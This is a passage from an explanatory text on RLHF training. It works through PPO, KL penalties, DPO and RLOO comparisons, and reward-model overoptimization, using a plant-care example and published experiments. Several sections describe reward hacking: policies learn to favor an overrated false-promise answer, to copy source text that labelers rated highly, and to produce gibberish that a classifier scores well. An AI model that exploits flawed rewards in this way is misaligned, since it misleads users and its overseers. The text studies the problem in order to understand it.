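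B becomes more common at β = 4, hardly changes at β = 1, and nearly disappears at β = 0.25, although its score is +1 throughout. A response gains probability only if its score is above $\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is the total before rescaling. This threshold rises as the penalty weakens, from 0.12 points at β = 4 to 0.96 at β = 1 and 1.86 at β = 0.25.

### Why the close variants gain most

At β = 1, A's probability falls by 0.474. C gains 58% of that, E 38%, B 3% and D about 1%, so nearly all of it goes to responses that start with "You are", as A does. A typical answer after training looks like a typical answer before training with the insult deleted, "probably" added and some advice attached.

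But the formula uses only each answer's original probability and score, not its wording. If C and D swapped wordings but kept their probabilities and scores, the full diagnosis would become the most common answer, with probability 0.425. C and B do well because they were already likely and scored reasonably. D's probability grows by the largest factor of the five, 7.7, but this only takes it from one answer in 1,000 to one in 130. C started out 150 times as probable as D, so at β = 1, D would have to score $\log 150=5.0$ points higher than C to match C's probability, and it scores only one point higher.

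If D had scored +2, the same as C, it would have stayed 150 times rarer than C at every value of β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason trained models lose variety, and that the objective itself can cause the loss even if the optimizer works perfectly. To counter this, they raise the scores of good but rare responses until the best policy makes them as common as a good response that was already likely. With C as the reference and β = 1, this would raise D's score from 3 to 7.0. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the method can only adjust the scores of responses it has drawn, and a group of 64 draws from the original model would include D only about 6% of the time.

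The policy in the β = 1 column has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of all policies with an average score of at least 1.71. If another policy reached that average with a smaller divergence, it would have a higher value under the objective, which is impossible because the formula's solution maximizes the objective.

We could also reach the same average by writing D 61% of the time and keeping the other four responses in their original proportions. That policy is 3.5 nats from the reference model instead of 0.75, but its average by the careful person's scores is much better, at 1.64 instead of 0.90. The smallest change that reaches a given average can therefore be a poor choice.

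The example assumes that a model's likely answers to one prompt resemble each other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) made relevant measurements in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo improve answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible, and compared each revision with its original. They also compared pairs of answers that the Llama model wrote independently to the same prompt.

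| Pair of answers | Shared tokens | Edit distance, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its minimal revision | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two independent answers by Llama | 39% | 1,258 |
| Llama's answer and an independent one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 |
| Answers by two other models | 18% | 1,203 |

"Shared tokens" means the tokens found in both answers as a share of all the tokens found in either. By this measure, two independent answers from the same model overlap almost as much as an answer and a deliberate light edit of it. The measure ignores word order, and edit distance depends heavily on length, so neither is a precise test of similarity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, which may have made its answers more alike. Still, the result supports the assumption, because it shows that an independent answer from the same model can easily look like a revision.

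### The same change, token by token

The policy chooses one token at a time, so the change has to happen in its next-token probabilities. If we treat each word and punctuation mark as a token, the five responses diverge in only four places:

| Text so far | Next token | Original probability | Probability at β = 1 | Contribution to KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | You | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.01 |
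| You are | probably | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| You are overwatering it | , | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| You are overwatering it. | Stop | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The third row serves as an example of how to calculate these numbers. Responses A, B and E all begin with "You are overwatering it", and only A continues with a comma. The comma's original probability is therefore $0.50/(0.50+0.30+0.049)=0.59$, and at β = 1 it is $0.026/(0.026+0.313+0.229)=0.05$. The entries in the last column are weighted by how often the policy reaches each place, and they add up to the 0.75 nats for whole responses. Removing the insult accounts for just over half of that total.

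At every other position, the next token is certain both before and after training. For example, "idiot" still follows the comma with probability 1, so the insult becomes less likely only because the comma does. In a real network, training would probably make "idiot" less likely after the comma too, because the same parameters determine both probabilities.

Changes can be similarly concentrated in real models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with another.

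PPO finds these places through its advantages. Suppose the value model's predictions are exact and λ is 0, so that each token's advantage is the change in the expected score. Under the original policy, the expected score is −0.27 at the start and −0.68 after "You are overwatering it", where the insult is the most likely continuation. The comma makes a score of −2 certain, so its advantage is −1.32. "Overwatering" gets −0.40, because choosing it rules out C. "Idiot" gets 0, because the score was already certain after the comma. In C, "probably" gets +2.28.

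Clipping spreads the change over many rounds. With ε = 0.2, if every round stops at the clipping limit, the probability of the comma takes at least 12 rounds to fall from 0.59 to 0.05, and that of "probably" takes at least six to rise from 0.15 to 0.43. Not all of those rounds have to include the question about yellow leaves. A batch holds hundreds of prompts, and if insults score badly on the others too, training on those prompts will also make insults less likely here, because all prompts share the same parameters.

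### PPO never edits the old answer

The software discards answer A after the PPO update, so the trained policy later writes B from the prompt alone. No step of a PPO round removes "idiot" from A and returns the edited answer.

An update on A also contains no information about which other answer is better. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a baseline, that each response has its own logit. With the average score of −0.27 as the baseline, A's advantage is −1.73. Drawing A once then changes the logits by these amounts, times the step size:

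| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.86 | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.002 | +0.08 |

The update uses only A's score. B's logit rises twice as much as C's because B was twice as probable, even though C has the higher score. The policy moves toward C in particular only when it samples C and C scores above average.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same rule for tokens. When training lowers the probability of a token from a bad answer, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. They argue that PPO's clipping and advantages change the size of these effects but not their pattern.

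One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems by penalizing only its wrong answers, never directly reinforcing a correct one. On the MATH test problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% that PPO reached using both right and wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone gave 74.1% and also reduced variety. With 256 attempts per problem, that model solved 91.2% of problems, while the original model and the one trained only on wrong answers both solved 96.9%.

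Lowering the probability of bad answers worked here because the model could already produce good ones. It solved most of the problems on the first attempt before this training. *ExPO* (2025) states that lowering the probability of bad samples won't be effective unless the model already gives the correct output a high probability.

The earlier question about the capital of Australia shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that after "It is", the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, "Melbourne" 0.0099 and "Canberra" 0.0001. The correction changes only one word, but if training pushes down "Sydney", the logit of "Melbourne" rises 99 times as much as that of "Canberra". If "Sydney" disappeared and the other two kept their relative odds, the model would answer "Melbourne" 99% of the time. Further training could then push down "Melbourne" too, so the model may eventually answer "Canberra".

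The penalty for this one-word correction is large. Raising the probability of "Canberra" to one half, with the other two in their old proportions, adds 3.9 nats. In the plant example, dropping the insult and keeping the other four answers in proportion adds only 0.69 nats. At β = 1, "Canberra" would have to score 9.2 points higher than "Sydney" to become as likely.

### Training methods that do edit

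Other methods do rewrite a rejected answer. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took the less preferred response from each pair in a standard dataset and asked another language model, Claude-2, to improve it with as few changes as possible. They trained a reward model to score the edited text higher than the original. In the plant example, this method would delete the comma and "idiot" from A and pair the result with A.

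Such a pair shows more clearly what was wrong than a comparison of A with D, which differ in almost every word. Xu and colleagues used such pairs to train a reward model that scores every token and averages those scores to rate the whole response. If the two texts have the same length and the reward model gives their shared tokens the same scores, those tokens cancel out of the comparison, and training depends only on the words that changed. Because PPO receives a reward at each token, it is easier to tell which tokens earned the score.

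The test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and Claude compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The version trained with edited pairs and token scores won 51.6% of comparisons, against 46.5% for ordinary PPO. With edited pairs and one score per response, it won 51.2%. Each figure has an uncertainty of 1.8 points, so the 0.4-point difference is little evidence that token scores helped, and nearly all of the measurable gain came from the edited data. Claude made the edits as well as judging the answers, which may have favored the method, and the figure for ordinary PPO came from an earlier study.

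D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also used their revised answers as training data. In one pair, the Llama model had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three, and the revision corrected the count but kept the outline of the answer. They trained on 32,000 such pairs with methods related to DPO rather than with PPO. The best model gained 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. Their comparisons suggest that the close match between the two answers mattered more than having a stronger model write the better one.

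Developers have also used the technique to train released models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a preference dataset of about 700,000 conversations, in which a panel of language models picked the best and worst of several responses. For the instruction-following part, the developers then revised the best response using the method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

An editor can replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" no matter how low a probability the policy assigns to "Canberra". An edited pair can therefore include an answer that PPO would almost never sample. But Xu and colleagues use the edits only to train the reward model, so the policy would still have to generate "Canberra" on its own during PPO.

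### Before and after in a real model

Ziegler and colleagues published random continuations of the same passages by their original and trained models. They sampled each continuation independently, so the first one from one model does not correspond to the first one from the other.

In one passage, a character mentions a great story about Paul Gibson, now the chairman of a board of supervisors. In one continuation from the original model, Gibson runs a violent campaign for the supreme court. In another, the speaker goes around the county telling everyone how amazing Gibson was. After training for cheerful text, all three printed continuations praise him, as the second original one does, and one calls him "a very nice guy, a true gentleman". They share few words with the original continuations, and none is an edit of one. Training seems to have made praise more frequent.

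The model trained to write vivid physical description produces continuations that look more like edits. In one passage, a woman kneeling behind a man promises never to lie to him. One continuation from the original model ends her speech with "I love you" and has him turn to her, his face a mask of pain. A continuation from the trained model also contains "I love you", but then the man leans his head back and closes his eyes. All three of the trained model's continuations include a bodily detail of this kind, compared with one of the original model's three. These examples illustrate the pattern but are too few to measure it.

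As with answer C, training a summarization model on human comparisons turned something it already did fairly often into its usual response. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the original model's summary began with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time. After training, this rose to 77.6%. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training reinforced copying because the original model's copied summaries were accurate. The resulting summaries could look very different from the original model's.

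The two style models also had KL targets of 10 and 6 nats, much larger than the 0.75 nats in the plant example at β = 1.

### When the reward model is wrong about one answer

In the plant example, the reward model overrates only E, which has a probability of 0.049 before training. The effect on the averages depends on how strong the penalty is:

| Average score | Original | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
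|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | −0.27 | 0.49 | 1.71 | 2.40 |
| Careful person | −0.45 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

As β falls, both averages rise at first, because most of the change comes from dropping the insult, which the careful person also rates as an improvement. The careful person's average peaks at about 0.91, at a β just below 1. Between β = 1 and β = 0.25, the reward model's average rises by another 0.7 points while the careful person's falls by 0.7, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. By then the insult has nearly gone, and most of the remaining gain in the reward model's average comes from writing E. The people running the training would see only the first row, which gives no sign of a problem.

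The penalty is smaller for E's false promise than for D's full diagnosis, which makes the false promise easier to reach. Always writing E would put the policy 3.0 nats from the reference model, while always writing D would put it 6.9 nats away. Per-token advantages don't help either, because they reward the exact token that leads to the false promise. Under the original policy, that token, "Stop", has an advantage of +1.29.

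With a still weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the best policy writes D 75% of the time and E 25%. The careful person's average rises to 2.0, at a divergence of 5.3 nats. The average rises only because the reward model gives D the highest score. If it gave E 3.5 points instead of 2.5, weakening the penalty would push the policy toward always writing E, and the careful person's average would fall toward −1. Even with the original scores, PPO might never reach the better policy, because it would so rarely sample D.

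Some evidence suggests that real reward models make this kind of mistake. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they systematically favor responses with high stated confidence. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

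*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) complicates this, reporting average reward-model scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with words that strengthen certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. On that scale, "certainly" would lower E's score, and "probably" would lower C's even more. The evidence that reward models penalize hedges is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they reward emphatic certainty. The study also found a bias against hedges in the human raters' choices, so the reward model may have learned this fault from people.

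The reward model may therefore give C less than +2. Suppose it takes off three points for "probably", so that C scores −1, while the careful person still gives it +2. At β = 1, C's probability then falls from 0.15 to 0.04 instead of rising to 0.43. B becomes the most common answer at 0.52, and E reaches 0.38. The careful person's average rating is 0.16, down from 0.90 with the original scores.

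## Do higher-rated models give better answers?

In the plant example, the careful person's average score rose with the reward model's for a while and then fell. Real projects have no correct scores to compare against, so researchers show people a response from the trained model next to one from another source and ask which is better. The result depends on who judges and where the other response comes from.

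The main tests with human judges date from 2019 to 2022 and used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They are outdated as a guide to current models, but they address the claim directly because they compared models before and after PPO.

### Cheerful and descriptive stories

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue book passages cheerfully, and another 5,000 to train one to continue them with vivid description. For each of 1,024 new passages, three labelers compared continuations from the original and trained models. At least two of the three preferred the cheerful model's continuation to the original's for 88% of passages, and the descriptive model's for 86%.

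Training on human comparisons also worked better here than training on an automatic measure of cheerfulness. Labelers preferred the cheerful model, trained on 5,000 comparisons, for 77% of passages over a model trained on the scores of a classifier for positive product reviews. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference, since the model trained on 5,000 still won 48% of the time against the one trained on 20,000.

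The same labeling company supplied both the training comparisons and the final judges. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows the model has learned to satisfy these labelers, but not that their ratings measure what matters. The labelers' taste also differed from the researchers'. When choosing the most cheerful of four continuations, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers 38% of the time.

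### The summarizers that copied

For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 comparisons per dataset and kept retraining the reward model as the policy improved. The labelers' verdicts look like a triumph until the last two rows:

| First source against second | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| PPO model against the original model | 96% | 91% |
| PPO model against a supervised model | 97% | 80% |
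| PPO model against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| PPO model against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

Each figure is the share of 1,024 texts for which most of three labelers preferred the first source. Taking the first three sentences, which requires no model, beat both the PPO model and the human writers. The PPO model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

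The fine-tuned model copied selectively. It began its summary with the post's first three words for 28.3% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that opened with "hi", "so" or the like. The original model also avoided such openings, though, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond giving copied text higher ratings.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so PPO reinforced it. They had told labelers to penalize false or redundant statements, but not copying. They checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and found that the PPO model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for the original model. The supervised model's summaries were accurate in 8 and 19 cases. It paraphrased more, and often swapped names or merged sentences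 wrongly.

On the second interpretation, the labelers were rating something other than quality. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to human-written summaries. A labeler can work fast by mainly checking whether sentences appear in the source. The ratings came in while the model was training, which made careless work harder to detect, and the researchers say they failed to catch it.

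The accuracy check supports the first reading as an explanation of how the copying began, but the second seems necessary to explain the wins over human writers. Weak human summaries may account for some of those wins, but the first three sentences seem unlikely to be the better summary of 97% of Reddit posts. On either reading, the reward model and PPO worked as intended, since the labelers did prefer the trained model's output. The problem was that the labelers chose summaries that differed from the ones the researchers wanted.

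Supervised training before PPO reduced the copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. The resulting model also had the highest score of the three trained models on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries. But labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. The model that copied less was too weak to use its own wording without losing accuracy, and the researchers found only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries accurate.

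### Closer supervision of the labelers

The next project tried to improve the ratings. In the earlier project, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, according to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web article about the work of Stiennon and colleagues. The new team hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing gives 50% agreement with two options and less with four.

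Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model about ten times as large 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model reached 70%, but labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. After the researchers controlled for length, the figure fell to 65%, so length accounts for about a quarter of the model's margin over 50%.

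PPO trained the models only on Reddit posts, but labelers also rated the larger model's news summaries above the human-written ones when length was controlled. This is better evidence of a general improvement than another good result on Reddit would be. OpenAI notes that the human-written summaries in both datasets are not of the highest possible quality, so beating them doesn't show that the model summarizes as well as a careful person. On Reddit posts, labelers gave the model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, but they also found inaccuracies.

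The study also lacks a comparison with supervised models trained on good demonstrations collected for a similar budget, which the team omitted because of cost. Its supervised models learned from Reddit users' own summaries. Liu and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which would favor comparisons at equal cost. Still, part of the gap between 61% and 43% may come from the weak summaries that the supervised model imitated.

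### How much PPO added to InstructGPT

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, and GPT-3 through neither. GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because its prompts lacked instructions suited to it. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to those prompts, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT only 71% of the time (±4 points).

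The comparison that isolates PPO is with the supervised model of the same size. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, give or take 2 points. (This version included the extra term for ordinary pretraining text, which made little difference to labelers' preferences.)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each training stage contributed. The PPO model's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and its 73.4% win rate against the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.02. The remaining 0.72 would be the gain from supervised fine-tuning, enough for the supervised model to beat GPT-3 about 67% of the time. On this estimate, slightly more than half of the total gain came from PPO.

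The estimate is rough, though, as another comparison in the paper shows. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks written as instructions. That model won 29.8% of comparisons with the supervised baseline. The formula then predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but labelers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time.

On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT added made-up content in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse there than a GPT-3 of equal size. These comparisons are also with GPT-3, so they show the combined effect of the two stages, not the effect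 of PPO alone.

The judging was more independent than in 2019. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had. Labelers also prioritized helpfulness when rating training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the model did well on a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on. However, neither group included the customers who wrote the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler may misread what a customer wanted.

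### PPO against DPO

By 2024 few researchers doubted that training on preferences helped, and the debate had shifted to whether PPO was worth the extra work. DPO is simpler to run, and the paper that introduced it reported better results than PPO's on a sentiment task. Two larger comparisons from 2024 favored PPO, but neither used human judges.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with supervised fine-tuning. They trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using the same labeled data for both, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The differences by skill were larger:

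| Skill | PPO minus DPO, points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's average safety gain comes almost entirely from one dataset, collected by Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers vote between two models' answers. PPO was 12.1 points safer on that dataset but 0.2 points less safe on average across the other four. Its truthfulness loss is largest on Nectar, at 8 points, but it was 2.2 points more truthful on UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave the best models. The coding gain is more consistent, with PPO ahead on all five datasets.

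In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, which has about 170,000 comparisons. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who trained on edited answers.) When GPT-4 chose between the two models' replies, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap looks smaller when GPT-4 compares each model's replies with the dataset's preferred replies, where PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

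Their explanation for PPO's lead is that DPO can favor responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reference model assigns two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the first two, and it reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability zero. A policy that assigns 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third therefore minimizes the loss. With PPO's KL penalty, the best policy still assigns zero to the third response.

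Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so Xu and colleagues ran a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO computes the penalty for moving away from the original model on responses the policy generates during training, while DPO uses only the stored pairs. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but when the data doesn't cover every response, many other policies also reach a low DPO loss.

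If this explanation is right, DPO should improve when its training pairs resemble the policy's own output, and it did. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, and 71.8% when that model was first fine-tuned further on the dataset's safe answers. Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers, with a learned reward model picking the better ones, raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. PPO's answers were still much more helpful, according to the dataset's own scoring model. In the dialogue test, repeated DPO narrowed PPO's lead to 36% wins and 28% losses, with 36% ties.

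Training PPO and DPO on the same amount of labeled data therefore doesn't make the comparison equal, because PPO also trains on fresh responses, which takes more computation. Readers may see this as an unfair advantage or as the point of the method. The results with repeated DPO suggest that fresh responses explain part, but not all, of PPO's lead in dialogue.

Tuning effort is another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues improved PPO by rescaling the advantages, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. The third step changes what "near the original model" means, since the penalty no longer measures distance from a frozen copy. On programming problems, these steps determined whether PPO helped or hurt. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems before PPO, 18.0% after plain PPO, and 44.4% after the improved version. The steps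 made little difference on dialogue, where scores from an outside reward model were 0.706 for plain PPO, 0.718 for the improved version and 0.611 for DPO, so PPO's lead over DPO there doesn't depend on the extra tuning.

### PPO against simpler policy gradients

Ahmadian and colleagues' results from the same year were much less favorable to PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, a plain policy gradient's win rate was 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's across their datasets and models, and RLOO beat PPO, DPO and RAFT on all of them.

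The two studies nearly overlap on one task. Both trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dialogue data, although one used Llama 2 and the other its predecessor. PPO beat DPO in one study. In the other, it did far worse than RLOO in the run with the suspiciously short replies, which probably also accounts for the 20.3-point figure. The disagreement is stronger evidence of how easily PPO fails than of how good it is when it works.

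Still, it's fair to object that a method is hard to use, and Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO takes specialist knowledge to tune. RLOO also led on Reddit summaries, where nothing obvious went wrong with PPO. For preference tasks with one score per response, the evidence favors RLOO as the safer first choice. It doesn't show that RLOO beats a well-tuned PPO, because neither Ivison and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested RLOO.

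There is less evidence of this kind for GRPO. Wei and colleagues compared it with PPO on mathematics and terminal tasks. Qi and colleagues did use a learned reward model, but they compared GRPO with their own method. Neither 2026 study shows whether people would prefer a GRPO model's answers to a PPO model's on open-ended questions.

### Whose ratings, and how good a reward model

The choice of ratings made more difference than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. The model's average benchmark score was 56.8 before this training and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 after it, depending on the dataset. That 9.5-point range is much larger than the 0.7-point difference between PPO and DPO. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by a language model, which scored each answer separately for several qualities. Averaging these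 scores worked better than using a single overall score.

The worst dataset contained votes by real people that Chatbot Arena collected in 2024. Training on them raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Like the copying summarizers, the model improved by the raters' standard but got worse by another standard its developers cared about.

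A more accurate reward model improved PPO only slightly in experiments by Ivison and colleagues. They first tested two reward models with best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-rated of 16 answers from the supervised model. This raised the average on long-answer benchmarks by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used the same reward models for PPO, the average over all 11 benchmarks was 62.2 with the smaller one and 62.8 with the larger. Most of that difference came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

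The best time to stop training also depended on the benchmark. With longer PPO training, scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which answer is better, but fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

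## Does staying near protect against faulty ratings?

As PPO training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising whether or not the answers improve. Stiennon and colleagues gave protection against this as one reason for the KL penalty. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from.
2. That text came from the original model, or from one close to it.
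3. A low KL divergence keeps the policy's responses in that region.
4. The penalty therefore stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

Premises 1 and 2 are roughly right. Premise 3 holds for some kinds of error but not others. In experiments, the penalty has limited the damage from faulty scores without removing the faults.

### Training with nothing to hold the policy back

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books, using their classifier for positive product reviews as the reward and no penalty for moving away from the original model. One passage breaks off just after the statement that a man had given a woman so much. In one continuation from the original model, she had been unable to give it back. Both printed continuations from the policy trained without a penalty read "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

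They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. The wording varied a little more but was still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly".

The classifier learned from real reviews, and these strings of words don't resemble any of them, so its failure here fits the first premise. But the samples only compare a penalty with no penalty, and they don't show whether a penalty prevents less obvious errors.

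### What the reward model has seen

The first premise is easy to overstate, because a reward model can also be wrong about text similar to its training data if the labelers misjudged that text, as they probably did with the copied summaries.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the project. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues mostly compared continuations by the original model. Ivison and colleagues used public datasets such as the Chatbot Arena votes, in which people compared answers by other models. With data like that, staying near the reference model may keep the policy near text that is rare in the reward model's training data.

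Even if the reference model wrote every response in the training data, the data cover only what that model writes fairly often. If it produces some kind of response once in a million draws, the chance of finding an example among 60,000 responses is about 6%. The reward model has no direct evidence about such responses. Whether the policy avoids them depends on how large the penalty is for producing them often.

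### How much score a nat can buy

Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy under the penalty then has the same bell curve, moved up by $\sigma^2/\beta$, at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. Eliminating β gives

$$\text{gain in average score}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Two nats buy a gain of two standard deviations, and eight nats buy four.

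Real training runs follow a similar pattern. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found nearly the same relationship, but with a bend at small divergences.

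If a quantity has a normal distribution under the reference model, the formula also gives the most that any policy at a given divergence can raise its average. For example, if the reward model's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a policy at 2 nats can gain at most 1 point of average score from errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for light-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. They show that the largest possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

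This supports the third premise well if the errors are light-tailed. But the relation that Bai and colleagues found involves the reward model's own score, so it can't show whether the responses improved. To find out, researchers need a second, more trustworthy rating of the same responses.

### Measuring overoptimization

Tracing such a curve with human raters would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.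 The PPO runs mostly used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here $a$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the errors pull it down later. Each method has its own values of both. Setting the derivative of the PPO formula to zero puts the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$, where the gold score is $b\,d$. The table uses invented values, with $a=1$ throughout:

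| KL divergence, nats | Gold score, b = 0.40 | Gold score, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

With $b=0.40$ the gold score peaks at about 20 nats, and with $b=0.35$ it peaks at about 41, so a modest improvement in the reward model can double the divergence at the peak. In the experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, while $a$ hardly changed under PPO. Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

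Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before seeing any data beyond n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, optimization would raise both in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute failures to unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, even beyond the point where it helps. This supports the first premise.

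The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

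### What the penalty changed

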